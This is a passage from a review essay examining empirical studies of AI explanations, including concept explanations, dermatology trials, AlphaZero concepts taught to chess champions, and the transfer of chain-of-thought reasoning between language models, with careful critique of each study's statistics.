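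The fox task comes closest to the situation that worries users, where a generally good model fails for no obvious reason. No heatmap helped people with this task. Colin and colleagues suggest that the highlighted parts of the two foxes look too similar for a heatmap to be enough. Concepts are meant to show what heatmaps miss, but people who had seen CRAFT's concepts did worse than people who had seen no explanations (49.4% correct against 58.8% in the last round).

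Even where heatmaps helped, the effect was moderate. The type of explanation accounted for about 9% of the variation in participants' scores for huskies and wolves (η² = 0.089) and 4% for leaves (η² = 0.042).

### Dermatologists and melanoma

People who can predict a model's output may still not make better decisions with its help. Researchers have studied such decisions in skin cancer, although few of the tools use concepts. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable tools for skin-cancer images. Image explanations appeared in 17 of them, and text explanations based on concepts familiar to dermatologists appeared in 8.

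In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a model that looks for characteristics dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation names the characteristics and outlines them on the photograph. They had 116 clinicians diagnose photographs first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the explanation.

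| | No help | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

(Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles.)

The model's diagnosis alone made the clinicians clearly more accurate. Adding the explanation raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). But it produced statistically significant increases in their confidence in their own diagnoses (12.25%) and their trust in the model (17.52%). The clinicians also agreed with the model more often. Their agreement with its wrong answers rose by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The study therefore doesn't establish that explanations increased overreliance, but it also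 provides no evidence that they reduced it.

The trust ratings are a poor guide to the model's reliability in other ways too. In the last phase, the model also displayed how certain it was, yet clinicians trusted its confident and uncertain answers almost equally (6.95 and 6.96 on a scale from 1 to 10). When clinician and model both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the model cited the same characteristics the clinician had picked earlier (a correlation of 0.23), as one would expect if people trust reasoning that resembles their own. Chanda and colleagues welcome the increase in trust because it may make doctors more willing to adopt such systems, but greater trust is only good for patients if doctors also notice when the system is wrong.

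Some of the increase may not have come from the concepts. The clinicians always saw the explanations last, after they had seen the same photographs with the model's diagnoses, and the explanations appeared alongside the outlines and the certainty display.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later trial in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 photographs, found a benefit. Detailed explanations in dermatological terms raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with using a model without explanations, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 36. The two trials conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since both estimates are positive and small. The rise in average accuracy also doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the model's wrong answers or just accepted more of its right ones.

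### Letting people change the concepts

Koh and colleagues only simulated corrections to a concept bottleneck model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people could make the corrections themselves by adjusting each concept with a slider.

In the larger of their two studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half the participants had an accurate model, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time in tests. The other half had a model that misread some cards and chose the best move 81.3% of the time.

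Seeing the concepts helped participants choose the best move. With the accurate model, they chose it 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggested move. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had about 13 people and the researchers tested for an effect in only one direction (p = 0.042). Testing in both directions would have roughly doubled the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

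It is also unclear whether the concepts improved anyone's judgement, because copying the model more often could explain much of the gain in accuracy. Participants who saw the concepts agreed with the accurate model 4.7 points more often and with the inaccurate one 3.5 points more often. They were 91.0% accurate with the accurate model, below that model's own accuracy, and 81.4% accurate with the inaccurate model, almost the same as that model's own.

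The sliders added no significant improvement in accuracy, and only 23 of the 52 people who had access to them used them. Furby and colleagues report that using the sliders raised agreement with the model from 77.1% to 86.7%. But they counted a move as agreement if it matched any of the model's suggestions, before or after an adjustment, so a player who moved the sliders until the model suggested the move she already wanted would count as agreeing.

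The other study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology, who each diagnosed ten photographs. The model diagnosed 70% of these correctly. The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they adjusted concepts and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues conclude that adjusting concepts helped the doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy.

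This doesn't follow, because the rate of agreement doesn't show which diagnoses the doctors accepted. Suppose the model gets seven of ten diagnoses right. A doctor who agrees with it seven times might accept the seven right diagnoses and be correct on all ten, or accept four right ones and all three wrong ones and be correct on only four. Doctors may also have used the sliders mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would lower agreement on those photographs whatever the sliders did. Their accuracy was 78.6% when they used the sliders and 78.0% when they didn't.

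The adjustments improved the model less than Koh and colleagues' simulation would suggest. People mostly made the concept scores more accurate, but this seldom improved the model's final answer, except with the inaccurate blackjack model. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 adjustments changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues think the model weights concepts differently than people expect.

### A summary that hides the reason for distrust

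The people discussed so far were deciding whether to accept a model's individual answers. Judges and regulators may instead have to decide whether to use a model at all, and an explanation that leaves out something important to that decision can be worse for them than no explanation.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked law students which information a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. They then deliberately built a model that used race and gender, which the students had rejected, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had wanted it to use.

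The explanations were short lists of if-then rules that reproduced almost all of the model's decisions. Like concept explanations, these rules use properties that people understand, but the properties are recorded facts about each defendant, so a network doesn't have to recognise them. Each of 41 law students saw either the model's real rules or one of three summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

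| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Match with the model's decisions | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Misleading summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large for that to matter. The students' comments also showed that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. The misleading summary worked despite a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

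The summary could match the model without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches the model perfectly can still mislead people. In their example, two properties always have the same value, and the model uses one while the explanation cites the other. The explanation and the model give the same answer in every case, but a person who objects to the property the model uses would never find out that the model uses it.

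They suggest letting people question a model interactively, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. When six other students could do this, only one trusted the model. The result is promising, but the group was very small, and the method relies on users knowing what to ask.

### Do explanations help when they make an answer easy to check?

In response to these results, defenders of explanations reasonably argue that an explanation can help people catch mistakes only if it makes checking an answer easier than working it out. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people will either ignore the explanation or accept the answer because it comes with one.

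The reply fits the results of Bansal and colleagues quite well. A person still has to read a review to check whether it is positive, even when words are highlighted, and the highlights may make it easier to stop reading too soon. In a pilot study with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues compared highlighting only the words that supported the model's answer with highlighting the words for and against it. People overrelied on the model less when they saw both, presumably because the highlights drew their attention to evidence against the answer, such as a complaint at the end of a review that started with praise.

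Blackjack should be an easier case, since anyone can compare "your cards total 16" with the cards on the table. Players with sliders did notice misread cards and kept correcting them throughout the study, while they adjusted correct concepts less and less. But concepts helped less with the inaccurate model, where the gain was 3.3 points, than with the accurate one, where it was 6.4. If checking were the main benefit, they should have helped more with the inaccurate model, because there were more errors to catch. This counts only slightly against the reply, because there were so few players per group.

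The melanoma study is harder to reconcile with it. The outlines showed clinicians where to look, so they could quickly check whether there really were black dots at the edge of a lesion. Judging whether the dots meant melanoma still took expertise. Clinicians with more experience of examining lesions under magnification did gain slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2), which is consistent with the reply. Even so, clinicians as a group accepted no fewer wrong diagnoses than before. In the eye-tracking trial, dermatologists also showed signs of greater mental effort when they disagreed with the model, so an explanation may make an answer easier to check without making it less tiring to reject.

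None of these studies varied how hard the answer was to check while keeping the rest of the explanation the same, so they can't show whether that difficulty explains their results. Without such a test, it is too easy to blame every disappointing result on an answer that was hard to check.

The reply is also limited, because the law students were judging a model rather than an answer. However many individual bail decisions they checked against the summary, they would not have found that the model used race. An explanation also doesn't have to be faithful to help in the way the reply describes. If black dots do indicate melanoma, pointing them out helps a clinician even if the model reached its diagnosis some other way.

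### Why user studies can't establish faithfulness

As the first section explained, neither better decisions nor favourable opinions show that an explanation is faithful. Opinions may not even depend much on the explanation. Furby and colleagues asked their blackjack players to rate the quality of the explanations on a scale up to 1. Those who saw the accurate model's concepts gave an average of 0.78, and those who saw only its suggested moves, without an explanation, gave 0.74.

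Prediction tests seem more promising, because they compare what people have learned with what the model does. Colin and colleagues checked whether the heatmaps that helped people most were also the most faithful according to a deletion test. They found no clear relationship, and some of the least useful heatmaps had the best faithfulness scores. Deletion is an unreliable test, so this result may be due as much to the measure as to the heatmaps. But it does mean that one kind of score can't be used in place of the other.

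Low scores are also ambiguous. The concepts for the fox model may have been wrong, or they may have been right but too hard for people to use after 15 examples.

High scores have the same weakness as the bail summaries. The husky and wolf photographs separate the animal from its background, so a high score is good evidence that people have learned to look at the background. But it doesn't show whether the model uses the snow or something that always appears with it. To find out, a researcher would need to test the model on photographs with one and not the other, which doesn't require participants.

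## Can people learn a model's concepts and use them alone?

Participants in the studies of trust either saw the model's answer or had to predict it. In a test of reuse, people answer new cases without the model and are scored on whether their answers are correct.

Explanations may exist largely to help people with new cases. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, ran five psychological experiments on explanations that cite a purpose, such as "we have hearts because they pump blood". People accepted such an explanation only if the purpose had helped to bring about the thing it explained, and the process followed a general, predictable pattern. Lombrozo and Carey propose, in an account they call "Explanation for Export", that one function of explanations is to pick out information that is likely to help with later predictions and interventions.

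If they are right, a good concept explanation should help its reader handle new cases better than the model's answers alone would. A concept that fits only one case would be of little use, even if it accurately describes what the model did there. Readers will also tend to apply a stated reason to the next case, whether or not it was the model's real reason. But the experiments measured which explanations people accept, not whether an explanation makes anyone better at a task. One group of researchers has tested for that improvement with four of the best chess players in the world.

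### Looking for what people don't already know

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. McGrath and colleagues could still read many human chess concepts from its network's activations (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their example of such knowledge is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. Chess suits the search because people have studied it for centuries and left a good record of what they know. New ideas are also easier to test in chess than at the frontier of science or medicine, where someone would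 have to try them in a laboratory or on patients.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task when it is passed to another person or program. A concept therefore has to be reusable, but it doesn't need a meaning that people already recognise, and the directions they found have no names.

The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games don't. They ran positions from both through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in. In one late layer, the count was 7,857 for grandmasters' games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. In the layer that produces the choice of move, it was 6,544 and 6,771. The same count for the board positions themselves was almost equal, at 730 and 728, so they argue that a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference.

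This argument is weaker than it looks because two sets of games can put the same pieces on the same squares but combine them differently, and a count of independent directions in the input could fail to detect the difference. The extra directions suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something unusual, but they don't show that it is worth learning.

### A direction from the moves not played

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, or lines, focusing on the most promising ones. The resulting search tree contains the line that AlphaZero rated highest and others that it rated lower.

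Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero had probably learned whatever separated them late in training.

For such a position, the researchers compared the activations along the preferred line with those along an inferior line. They wanted a direction $v$ on which the preferred line scores at least as high at every step:

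$$\text{minimise } \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the inferior one. The norm $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the direction involves few activations. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

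Suppose a layer has three activations and each line is two moves long. The preferred line's activations exceed the inferior line's by (2, 0, 1) after the first move and by (2, 1, −1) after the second. Suppose also that the preferred line has to lead by at least 1, because without a minimum, an all-zero $v$ would qualify. The direction (0, 2, 1) gives a lead of exactly 1 at both steps, but its numbers sum to 3. The direction (0.5, 0, 0) gives the same leads with a sum of 0.5, so the method chooses it.

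The full method compares the preferred line with several inferior ones that branch off at different moves. When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the preferred line should have less of the concept, so the researchers reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

These conditions are easy to satisfy. The late layer has 16,384 activations, while a pair of lines gives only one condition per move, so some direction will nearly always fit, even if the lines differ by chance. TCAV has a similar problem, because any two sets of pictures yield a direction. Meeting the conditions also shows only that the direction distinguishes the preferred line from the others, not that AlphaZero preferred the line because of the concept.

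### Filtering out what can't be taught

The first filter tests whether another program can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues look for more positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They call these positions prototypes and split them at random into a training set and a test set.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that plays reasonable chess but doesn't seem to have the concept. The researchers choose the latest version that agrees with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train it on the first set until its move probabilities resemble the teacher's, then count how often the two choose the same move in the test set.

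A weak player will improve after studying almost any moves by a much stronger one, so the researchers also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students improved more with the prototypes than with the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as it would have after between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play.

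Training on the prototypes also improved the student's play in random positions more than training on random positions did. If the prototypes taught only one concept, most of the benefit should have appeared where that concept applies. The concepts may be useful across many kinds of position, or the prototypes may simply be good study material, perhaps because each one has a clear best plan. The same doubt applies to the human players.

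This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A rate that high makes sense if directions are so easy to find that most apply to one position or to nothing in particular.

### Filtering out what people already play

The second filter asks whether the direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. From each set of games, Schut and colleagues extract a list of basis directions, which capture the main ways in which the activations vary. They then try to rebuild the concept direction from the first $k$ items on each list:

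$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error left after the best attempt to rebuild the concept from human directions, and the second is the error left with AlphaZero's. If the concept is (0.6, 0.8) and the human games supply only (1, 0), the attempt misses the 0.8 and the squared error is 0.64. If AlphaZero's games supply only (0, 1), the error is 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is positive, so the concept passes. Schut and colleagues required a positive score for every value of $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

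A concept can get a positive score even if people have already thought of it. Human games show only what people played, and a player may understand a plan but consider it too risky against a human opponent. The filter also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent human games, so it misses anything in them that the network doesn't represent. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective and that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage. The new part may be the kind of position in which the idea works.

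### Positions in place of a definition

A chess player can't use a direction in a space of 16,384 activations, so Schut and colleagues used the prototypes as puzzles. A player looks for the best move in a position, then compares it with AlphaZero's. Chess coaches already teach this way, with sets of puzzles on one theme. Schut and colleagues didn't try to put the concepts into words, because any description would have to use existing terms and might reduce a new idea to an old one.

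In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square in both lines, but in AlphaZero's line the pawn has moved, which leaves Black's king less secure. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and still have the better position. According to Schut and colleagues, White would be lost in that line if the pawn weren't on h6.

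In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position over the long term, often by placing the pieces better. They admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples share or why they form a distinct concept. They also compared the direction with known chess concepts and found links to "space", the territory a player controls, and to recapturing pieces. These links help a little, but they don't give a definition that anyone could apply.

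### Four world champions

The four players in the study were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again without help.

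Schut and colleagues randomly assigned each puzzle to the first or third phase. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

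(For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues report a rise of 6%, which seems to overlook that the last phase had one puzzle fewer.)

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing AlphaZero's continuations and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The players described the ideas as "clever", "very interesting" and "something new", and one called a move "not natural". Some found the positions hard even with the solution in front of them, and one wrote of "a very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments are reasonable evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar to people who know chess about as well as anyone does. They are weaker evidence of learning, because a player can admire a plan and still miss the next one like it.

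### What the players learned

The last phase tests reuse, because the players had to apply whatever they had learned to new puzzles without AlphaZero's help. But they could have improved even if the concept directions misrepresented AlphaZero's reasons.

The numbers are small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That error appears too small for their own counts. They found eight gains and two losses across 13 concepts, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least 0.30, whatever the size of each change. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence for it would be much weaker than the reported figures imply. A simpler check ignores the size of the changes. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes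 would be gains 5% to 6% of the time. Even this check treats the concepts as independent, although each player contributed three or four.

Part of the problem is luck in the choice of puzzles. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so one or two unusually hard ones in the first phase would make players appear to have learned by the third. Reversing the order of the two sets for half the players would have reduced this risk, but each concept had only one player.

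The greater weakness is that the study had no control group. Instead of the concepts, the players may have learned that these puzzles call for a slow, odd-looking move in place of the natural one. A player who noticed this after the second phase would more often reject her first idea and agree with AlphaZero, without having understood any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players routinely look for hidden ideas, so they are harder to prime than weaker ones. That is plausible, but the first player's rise from 0 to 5 fits a change in what he was looking for as well as it fits his learning three new concepts.

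The researchers also trained the student network on random positions as a control, but they had no similar control for the players. They could have added one without recruiting more world champions, by having each player solve puzzles before and after the second phase for a concept that phase left out. If the players had improved as much on those puzzles as on the concepts they studied, that would have suggested priming or practice. A smaller improvement would have been evidence that they had learned the concepts they studied.

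Such a comparison would also have shown what the concept directions contributed. The players saw a strong engine's moves in selected positions, but never a direction, a name or a score. Chess players have long learned by studying engines' games. The directions matter for teaching only if players learn more from positions selected with them than from other instructive positions in AlphaZero's games. The experiments with the student network suggest that a program, at least, learns more from them than from random positions.

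The study also did not measure later play. It reports no games, rating changes or retest after a few weeks. A player given a puzzle knows there is something to find, but in a game she has to notice for herself, with a clock running, that the position calls for an unusual plan. The ideas may also be of limited use against people. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move against itself, while human players try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy.

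Early and late accounts of the work differ in how much they claim. In the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wrote that the four grandmasters' results show that top experts can learn the concepts. The published article states that the results should be seen only as a proof of concept, and an abstract on the Oxford research group's website calls the human study "preliminary". The more cautious reading is better because the four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its ideas, but they may not have learned specific concepts.

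Outsiders can repeat only part of the work, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles, so others could run the missing comparison with weaker players, although those players might need to be taught differently. For later studies, the researchers suggest larger groups, more time to study, and letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the learning phase. Trying her own moves would let a player find out why her plan fails, which she can't learn from a list of correct moves.

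### Concepts in unfamiliar positions

A concept is worth teaching to people if it still applies in unfamiliar situations. Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on each player's back row before the game, is a convenient test of this. The rules and strategic principles stay almost the same, but memorised openings become useless.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used it to test how far a chess network's activations reflect human concepts. The network is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million parameters, not AlphaZero, and it chooses a move without searching ahead. It plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is closer to an amateur at Chess960.

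The researchers chose six human concepts, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost, a secure square for a knight deep in the opponent's territory. For standard chess, they used an existing collection of labelled positions. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained classifiers to detect each concept from the network's activations. One of their three methods adapts the sparse directions of Schut and colleagues. These are its accuracies, where guessing would give about 50%:

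| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
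| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Accuracy fell for every concept when the starting positions changed. The drops ranged from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods, less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of an abstract understanding of the concepts.

The drop may come partly from the researchers' classifiers rather than from the network. Concept directions learned from one set of photographs often fail on another, and a direction learned from standard chess may fail on Chess960 too, even if the network represents the concept in both games. If so, training the classifiers on Chess960 should have restored the accuracy, but the last column shows that it mostly didn't. This supports Lomasov and colleagues, although 40 examples per concept are few for learning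 a direction among 1,024 activations. The network's much weaker play at Chess960 is better evidence that what it learned doesn't carry over.

Accuracy also fell with depth. At the second and fifth of the network's 18 layers, the classifiers detected most concepts 70–85% of the time, but by the fifteenth layer this was typically 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift from human-like to "alien" representations. But it may simply be that the early layers are close to the description of the board, which is enough to work out whether a knight has an outpost, while the later layers are used to produce a move and can lose information that isn't needed for that. Low accuracy there shows that these human concepts are hard to detect, but it doesn't show that the network has replaced them with other concepts.

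A player who understands why a knight is strong on an outpost can use the idea in the unfamiliar positions of Chess960, whether or not the network she learned it from can, while someone who has learned only what AlphaZero's solutions look like in certain familiar positions probably can't. The last phase of the grandmaster study couldn't distinguish between these two players, because Schut and colleagues selected its puzzles by the same rule as the teaching puzzles. Chess960 puzzles that call for the same plans would be a harder test of whether the concept had transferred.

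## Can other models use an explanation?

Researchers have also tested reuse by giving one model's explanation to another model, which is easier than arranging a study with world chess champions. The explanation has transferred if the second model reaches the same answer as the first, and it has helped with the task if the second model is also right more often than before. The chess study ran a test of this kind with its student network, although that network learned from positions instead of words.

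Most of these tests use a chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. A chain of thought contains reasons in ordinary words but no measure of how much each one affected the answer, so the results apply to lists of weighted concepts only by analogy.

### Passing on the reasoning

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One task, MedCalc-Bench, provides a note about a patient and asks for a clinical value. The other, Instruction Induction, provides five pairs of inputs and outputs and asks for the rule that links them. The researchers used 100 examples of each and passed on the reasoning in four steps:

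1. The first model writes its reasoning about a problem.
2. OpenAI's o4-mini deletes every sentence that states the answer and leaves the rest unchanged.
3. The researchers insert this text where the second model's own reasoning would go, between the markers that open and close it.
4. The second model writes only the answer.

On MedCalc-Bench, giving models the same reasoning raised agreement between their answers from 25% to 66%. This is high, since a single model that reasoned about the same problem more than once gave the same answer only 20% to about 50% of the time. On Instruction Induction, agreement rose from 54% to 62%, but agreement there means how similar two answers are in meaning, so the two benchmarks' results aren't comparable.

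Models that agree can still be wrong. With shared reasoning, average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench never exceeded 41%. Two models can't agree on the right answer more often than they are right, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least a quarter of the comparisons. Agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy. When Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model on the task, agreement between models that received its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

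### Corrected and spoiled answers

The table shows how many of the 100 MedCalc-Bench problems each model solved with reasoning from different sources, after the deletion of stated answers.

| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron (1.5B) | OpenThinker (7B) | GPT-OSS (20B) | QwQ (32B) | DAPO (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
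| GPT-OSS | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| QwQ and DAPO combined | 39 | 37 | 41 | 41 | 40 |

GPT-OSS solved 45 problems without any reasoning and 24 with Nemotron's reasoning, so Nemotron's reasoning made at least 21 correct answers wrong. QwQ's reasoning raised Nemotron's score from 10 to 34, so it corrected at least 24 answers. The actual numbers may be higher, because gains and losses partly cancel out in the scores.

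Receivers tended to end up near the accuracy of the model that wrote the text. With OpenThinker's reasoning, every model solved between 21 and 26 problems, and OpenThinker itself solved 24. This makes sense if the text passes on a method, because a receiver that follows a faulty calculation will get the wrong result. Borrowed reasoning can therefore lower a strong model's accuracy. None of the texts in the table improved on GPT-OSS's score of 45.

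### A text that no single model wrote

The last row of the table comes from a method that assembles one explanation from several models. QwQ and DAPO each generate three continuations of the reasoning, up to 15 tokens long. GPT-OSS scores all six, and the researchers add the one to which it assigns the highest probability per token. They repeat this until either QwQ or DAPO ends its reasoning.

Pal and colleagues report that combined texts increased agreement more than any other source of reasoning. Average accuracy with combined texts was 38% to 40%, about the same as with GPT-OSS's text alone (39%).

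Two of these models supplied the pieces of a combined text and a third selected among them, so the text can't be a faithful record of how any of them would have reached its answer. Combined texts still transferred best, which makes them a clear case of explanations that can be reused without being faithful.

People's ratings of the reasoning only partly matched how useful it was to other models. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare rated reasoning from four sources, and sources that produced more agreement between models also got higher ratings. But they rated GPT-OSS's reasoning 1.16 points lower than DAPO's on a five-point scale for clarity, even though the two were about equally helpful to other models. The participants didn't use the reasoning to solve anything themselves.

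### Predicting a model from its explanation

A second model can also use an explanation to predict the first model's behaviour, as in the tests by Mayne and colleagues. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several kinds of explanation this way. They used three older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. Some questions can't be answered from the passage, and the right response to those is "NA".

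A judge model, GPT-5-mini, receives the first question, the tested model's answer to it, and the second question. It then predicts the tested model's answer to the second question. The score is how many percentage points the exact-match rate rises when the judge also receives an explanation of the first answer.

Some of the explanations were feature attributions. The researchers changed parts of the passage and measured which changes affected the answer most. They then put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

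| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reasoning text helped most. The rewritten attributions read more smoothly than the templates, but they lost most of the benefit. The size of the gains depends on the judge. When Hong and Roth repeated the test for Llama with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, reasoning text still added 17.9 points, but the most influential sentence added only 3.9.

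### Does the text describe the task or the model?

If one model's text helps every other model, the simplest explanation is that the text contains information about the task. For example, any model that followed Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 would get 95, although Haiku seems to have added the numbers another way. The fact that a text helps other models is therefore weak evidence that it describes the first model's computation.

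Failed transfer isn't good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful either. If a model chose an answer because it was listed first, an accurate report of that reason wouldn't help another model find the right answer.

A text may contain information about both the task and the model that wrote it. If so, it should help more in predicting its own writer than in predicting other models. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model. Llama's text added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that the text contains mainly information about the task, but also some signals specific to the model.

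The difference of 5.8 points overstates those signals, because it compares predictions of different models, and some models are harder to predict than others. Mistral's text shows the problem. It added 18.4 points for Mistral, 19.0 for Llama and 21.8 for Qwen, so by the same reasoning it would describe both of the other models better than its own writer. A fairer comparison keeps the predicted model fixed and changes only the text:

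| Model to predict | Its own text | Other models' texts, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |

A model's own text worked better than each borrowed text in all six comparisons, so the advantage may well be real. But the difference was only 16 to 37 questions out of 1,204, and another model's text provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models.

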